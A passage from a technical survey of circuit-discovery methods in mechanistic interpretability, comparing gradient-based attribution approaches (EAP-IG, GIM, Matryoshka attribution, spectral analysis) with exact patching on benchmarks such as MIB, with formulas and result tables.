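The same correction raised the error by 52% for indirect objects in Qwen2.5 and did not clearly reduce it for subject-verb agreement in either model. One likely reason is that a head's profile comes from prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15.

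Learning the profiles also takes time that could go to exact tests. From the times they measured, Zhang and colleagues project that correcting the averages makes up for this time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where it helps. Using profiles to choose 16 heads to test per prompt makes up for it after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, again only where it helps. These ranges include a variant that learns from second derivatives instead of exact tests.

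For an analysis of 1,000 prompts, testing the heads with the largest estimates was significantly better than other ways of choosing heads in 108 of 120 comparisons, and no learned choice beat it. For 10,000 prompts, learned choices of 16 heads lowered the error on indirect objects by 12% in Qwen3 but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5.

Most studies of a single behaviour use far fewer prompts than that, and exact tests of whole heads are fast. On the factual task, each test in Qwen3-8B took about 0.009 seconds, so patching all 1,152 heads would take about 10 seconds per prompt, or 1.4 hours for 500 prompts.

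## Do better estimates find better circuits?

Many researchers estimate the effects of nodes and edges to find a circuit, the subset that carries out a behaviour. Improved gradient methods tend to find better circuits, but not always because their estimates are closer to the exact effects. In one model, ranking edges by exact effect gave a worse circuit than several gradient methods did. Exact patching tests each edge while the rest of the model stays intact, but a circuit has to work when everything outside it has been replaced.

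### From a ranking to a circuit

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting those into queries, keys and values separately. The simplest way to build a circuit is to rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top $n$. The resulting circuit can be disconnected. For example, if it keeps the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 but none of the edges into 8.6, 8.6 passes on only counterfactual information.

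Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem by building the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then prune any node that is not connected to both the input and the output.

To test the circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt but replace what every other edge carries with its value from the counterfactual run. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, node $v$ receives

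$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,z_u + (1-i_{uv})\,z_u^{\text{cf}}\big).$$

Here $z_u$ is what node $u$ computes during this test, from inputs that may themselves be partly counterfactual. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the metric that it preserves:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{counterfactual})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{counterfactual})}.$$

For the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues made counterfactual prompts by replacing the second mention of the subject with a third name. The logit difference averaged 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the counterfactual ones, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2.29 has a faithfulness of (2.29 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or 0.60.

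### Averaging gradients over blended prompts

Edge attribution patching uses the gradient on the clean prompt, which can be close to zero even for an important edge. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If $e$ and $e^{\text{cf}}$ are the prompts' token embeddings and $x_v$ is the input of node $v$, the score is

$$\hat I(u\to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{cf}}-z_u\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\,e^{\text{cf}}+\frac{k}{S}(e-e^{\text{cf}})}.$$

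With $S=1$, this is ordinary edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, though three gave similar results. In the earlier example of a flat softmax, a name mover's score difference fell from 6 on the clean prompt to −2 on the counterfactual. If a blend brings the difference to 2, the softmax is about 40 times as steep as on the clean prompt, so edges into the head's query no longer look unimportant. Blending also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a metric, since its gradient is zero only on the clean prompt.

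Blending the embeddings changes every activation in the model at once, so the scores need not converge to the exact effect of any one edge. By contrast, integrated gradients along a single patch, which changes one activation, converge to that activation's exact effect.

Another version, which Marks and colleagues developed for sparse autoencoder features, blends activations instead of inputs. It has to treat each attention layer and each MLP separately, because changing an early layer would alter the later ones. At five steps each, the embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small require 125 runs, compared with five for blended inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

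They compared circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG did better than edge attribution patching on four:

- **Years:** faithfulness was about 0.1 higher for small circuits.
- **Capitals and countries:** it was at least 0.2 higher at every size.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** edge attribution patching found no faithful circuit below 1,000 edges. It had missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and pruning reduced its circuits of 100 and 200 edges to nothing.
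- **Categories** (such as "diamonds, and other gems"): with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric, EAP-IG reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while edge attribution patching was only halfway there.

On the indirect object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while a circuit built using scores from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8. Exact patching also did better than both methods on the gender bias task for circuits of up to 500 edges.

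EAP-IG improved on edge attribution patching without being more accurate by every measure. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. Its top edges overlapped more with the exact top edges, but only for about the first 50. Accuracy at the top probably matters most, because a circuit uses only a small part of the ranking.

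Using gradients from both the clean and counterfactual prompts may also matter more than using the blends between them. Averaging just those two gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

Earlier studies often judged a method by how many parts of a known circuit it recovered. Hanna and colleagues show that this is risky, because the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained 90% of the nodes in the published indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

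### Two benchmark scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges. It combines the results into two scores, which Edin and colleagues define as

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the proportion of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is better when lower.

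A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size below 100% would do better on CPR, scoring 1.37, but worse on CMD, scoring 0.37. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

Edin and colleagues compared methods on 11 combinations of model and task, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The first four columns of results are CPR scores:

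| Method | Average | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Average CMD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.30 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 0.07 |
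| Exact edge patching | not run | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not run |

GIM, which modifies the backward pass to account for interactions, had the best average CPR and needs only one backward pass. Exact edge patching narrowly beat it in GPT-2 but did much worse in Qwen. Since exact patching has no estimation error, its low scores in Qwen must come from choosing a set of edges by their separate effects. Information Flow Routes, which assigns each part a share that doesn't depend on which answer the part supports, had an average CPR of only 0.40.

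GIM's advantage disappears on CMD, where it ties with EAP-IG. The benchmark ranks edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR. Edin and colleagues therefore suggest that GIM is better at separating parts that help from parts that hurt. They also object that CMD penalises a method for correctly including parts that hurt, because small circuits that contain them have low faithfulness.

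CPR has the opposite bias. It rewards circuits that do the task better than the model, so a good score can mean the circuit leaves out real parts of the mechanism. CMD is closer to measuring faithfulness in the usual sense, while CPR is better for finding the parts that support an answer.

Arora and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that CPR depends mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges make up four fifths of the range of sizes it covers, although researchers usually want circuits with 1% or 2%. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model.

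### Replacing one part or many

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports nearly the opposite result for GIM. Zhang and Wang compared estimates for single heads with exact patching, and GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Three of their indirect-object tests used the same models as MIB. The errors are for the five most important heads, in percent:

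| Model | Error, attribution patching | Error, GIM | CPR, edge attribution patching | CPR, GIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 18.07 | 54.71 | 1.20 | 2.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 25.65 | 1.29 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 30.56 | 0.85 | 2.54 |

The results are compatible because one test replaces a single head and the other replaces many edges together. If $\delta_i$ is the change in part $i$, the effect of replacing a set $C$ is, to second order,

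$$I(C) \approx \sum_{i\in C} I(i) + \sum_{i<j}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$ contains the metric's mixed second derivatives for parts $i$ and $j$. The single-head test includes only the first sum. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so even weak interactions can add up.

Suppose part C adds 1 to the logit difference, and either A or B is enough to add another 3. A hundred other parts do nothing. Replacing C alone lowers the logit difference by 1, while replacing A or B alone has no effect. A ranking by exact effects therefore puts C first and ties A and B with the hundred parts that do nothing. A circuit that contains only C has a faithfulness of 0.25.

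Now suppose another method gives A and B a score of 1.5 each, half their joint effect. A circuit with only A has a faithfulness of 0.75, and adding B and C raises it to 1. But in the single-part test, the scores for A and B are each wrong by 1.5.

The two tests also differ in that MIB uses only the order and signs of the scores, while Zhang and Wang measured errors in their size. A method that halved every effect would find the same circuits but have large errors. This could explain part of GIM's poor result, since GIM divides gradients by 2 at several points. It can't explain all of it, because GIM was worse than attribution patching at identifying the important heads for year completion in GPT-2, the one case where GIM had a smaller error.

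Zhang and Wang's own correction raised the overlap between the estimated and exact top five heads on that task from 70.1% to 83.2%. They call this better circuit recovery, but exact patching had selected the reference heads one at a time, so the result shows that the correction finds individually important heads, not that these heads work as a circuit. They also report improvements on MIB.

### Learning the ranking directly

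Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains the scores on the circuit test itself. Every component starts with a score $s$ of zero, and each training step does the following:

1. It picks a prompt pair and a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. It gives each component a mask value $\sigma(s+c_k)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the values add up to $k$.
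3. It runs the model with each component's output blended with its counterfactual value. A mask value of 0.7 keeps 70% of the output.
4. It uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the scores.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, keeping one gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and keeping two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with $k$, the number of components kept, so a single ranking provides nested circuits of all sizes.

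Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of basic gradient descent are close to a weighted form of integrated gradients, with the average score subtracted. The gradients come from runs in which all components are replaced to the same degree. This may explain why integrated gradients can improve circuits without estimating single patches more accurately. Integrated gradients measure how much a component matters when the others are partly replaced too, which is closer to the conditions under which circuits are tested.

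On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, edge-level Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on CPR, and the runner-up scored 1.95. A score of 5.6 requires an average faithfulness of about 7 across circuit sizes below 100%, which means that, on average, these circuits produce a far larger logit difference than the full model. The score is therefore evidence that the method is good at selecting helpful edges, but not that its circuits closely match the model.

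Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one. It gives small circuits more weight by averaging over the logarithm of their size. Matryoshka attribution did better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Choosing small values of $k$ more often during training put it ahead, but made its CPR somewhat worse.

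The choice of method may matter less for attention heads than these scores suggest. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components, the weaker gradient methods ranked MLPs differently from Matryoshka attribution but ranked heads similarly.

### Finding circuits without counterfactual prompts

All these methods depend on the counterfactual prompt, and changing it can change the circuit they find. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, assumes that the gradients for different wordings of a prompt share the directions that matter for the task.

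They took 100 prompts per task, wrote five paraphrases of each, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. They averaged the gradients over paraphrases, applied singular value decomposition to the result for each attention layer and MLP, and kept the directions that held 95% of the squared size. A head's score is the product of two numbers: how consistently its layer's gradients point the same way across prompts, and how much of the retained directions lies in the head's weights.

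Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings by patching growing numbers of heads in GPT-2 small. On the six tasks they highlight, the method roughly matched or beat edge attribution patching and EAP-IG. On four of those tasks, it beat both for the first ten heads. On the indirect object task, the top ten heads from both the method and EAP-IG all belonged to the published circuit. Ranking heads only by the size of the gradients gave results close to a random ranking, so the shared directions must provide most of the information.

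This is good evidence that paraphrases can replace counterfactual prompts for ranking heads in a small model. The method still needs a contrasting answer when the metric is a logit difference, and it uses only the gradients of each head's value and output matrices, not those of the query and key matrices. Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual prompts to test the rankings, and they did not compare the method with GIM or Matryoshka attribution.

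### Do circuits hold across prompts and tasks?

A circuit can be faithful on average and still depend on the prompts used to find it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* cites a 2026 variance analysis of EAP-IG by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, who found its results unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

In the study that found little overlap between the circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching, Li and Subramani also measured how circuits vary between prompts and between tasks. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on tasks that included indirect objects, addition and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a prompt's circuit as the highest-scoring 10% of components, and a task's circuit as the components that appear in the circuits of at least half its prompts.

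Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's outputs to zero and tested accuracy on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. For example, drops of 60 and 55 percentage points give a gap of 5 points.

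| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and whole MLPs were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

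The low specificity comes largely from MLPs. They made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the first token, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani's results are therefore weaker evidence about heads than about components in general.

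Zhang and colleagues compared 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and identified seven heads that mattered mainly for indirect objects. Six are S-inhibition heads, name movers or backup name movers in the published circuit, and the seventh, 8.3, is not part of it. Keeping only the directions associated with heads from this group raised the logit difference by 0.67 for indirect objects and lowered it on the other 11 tasks. Nine heads in the first three layers raised it on all 12 tasks.
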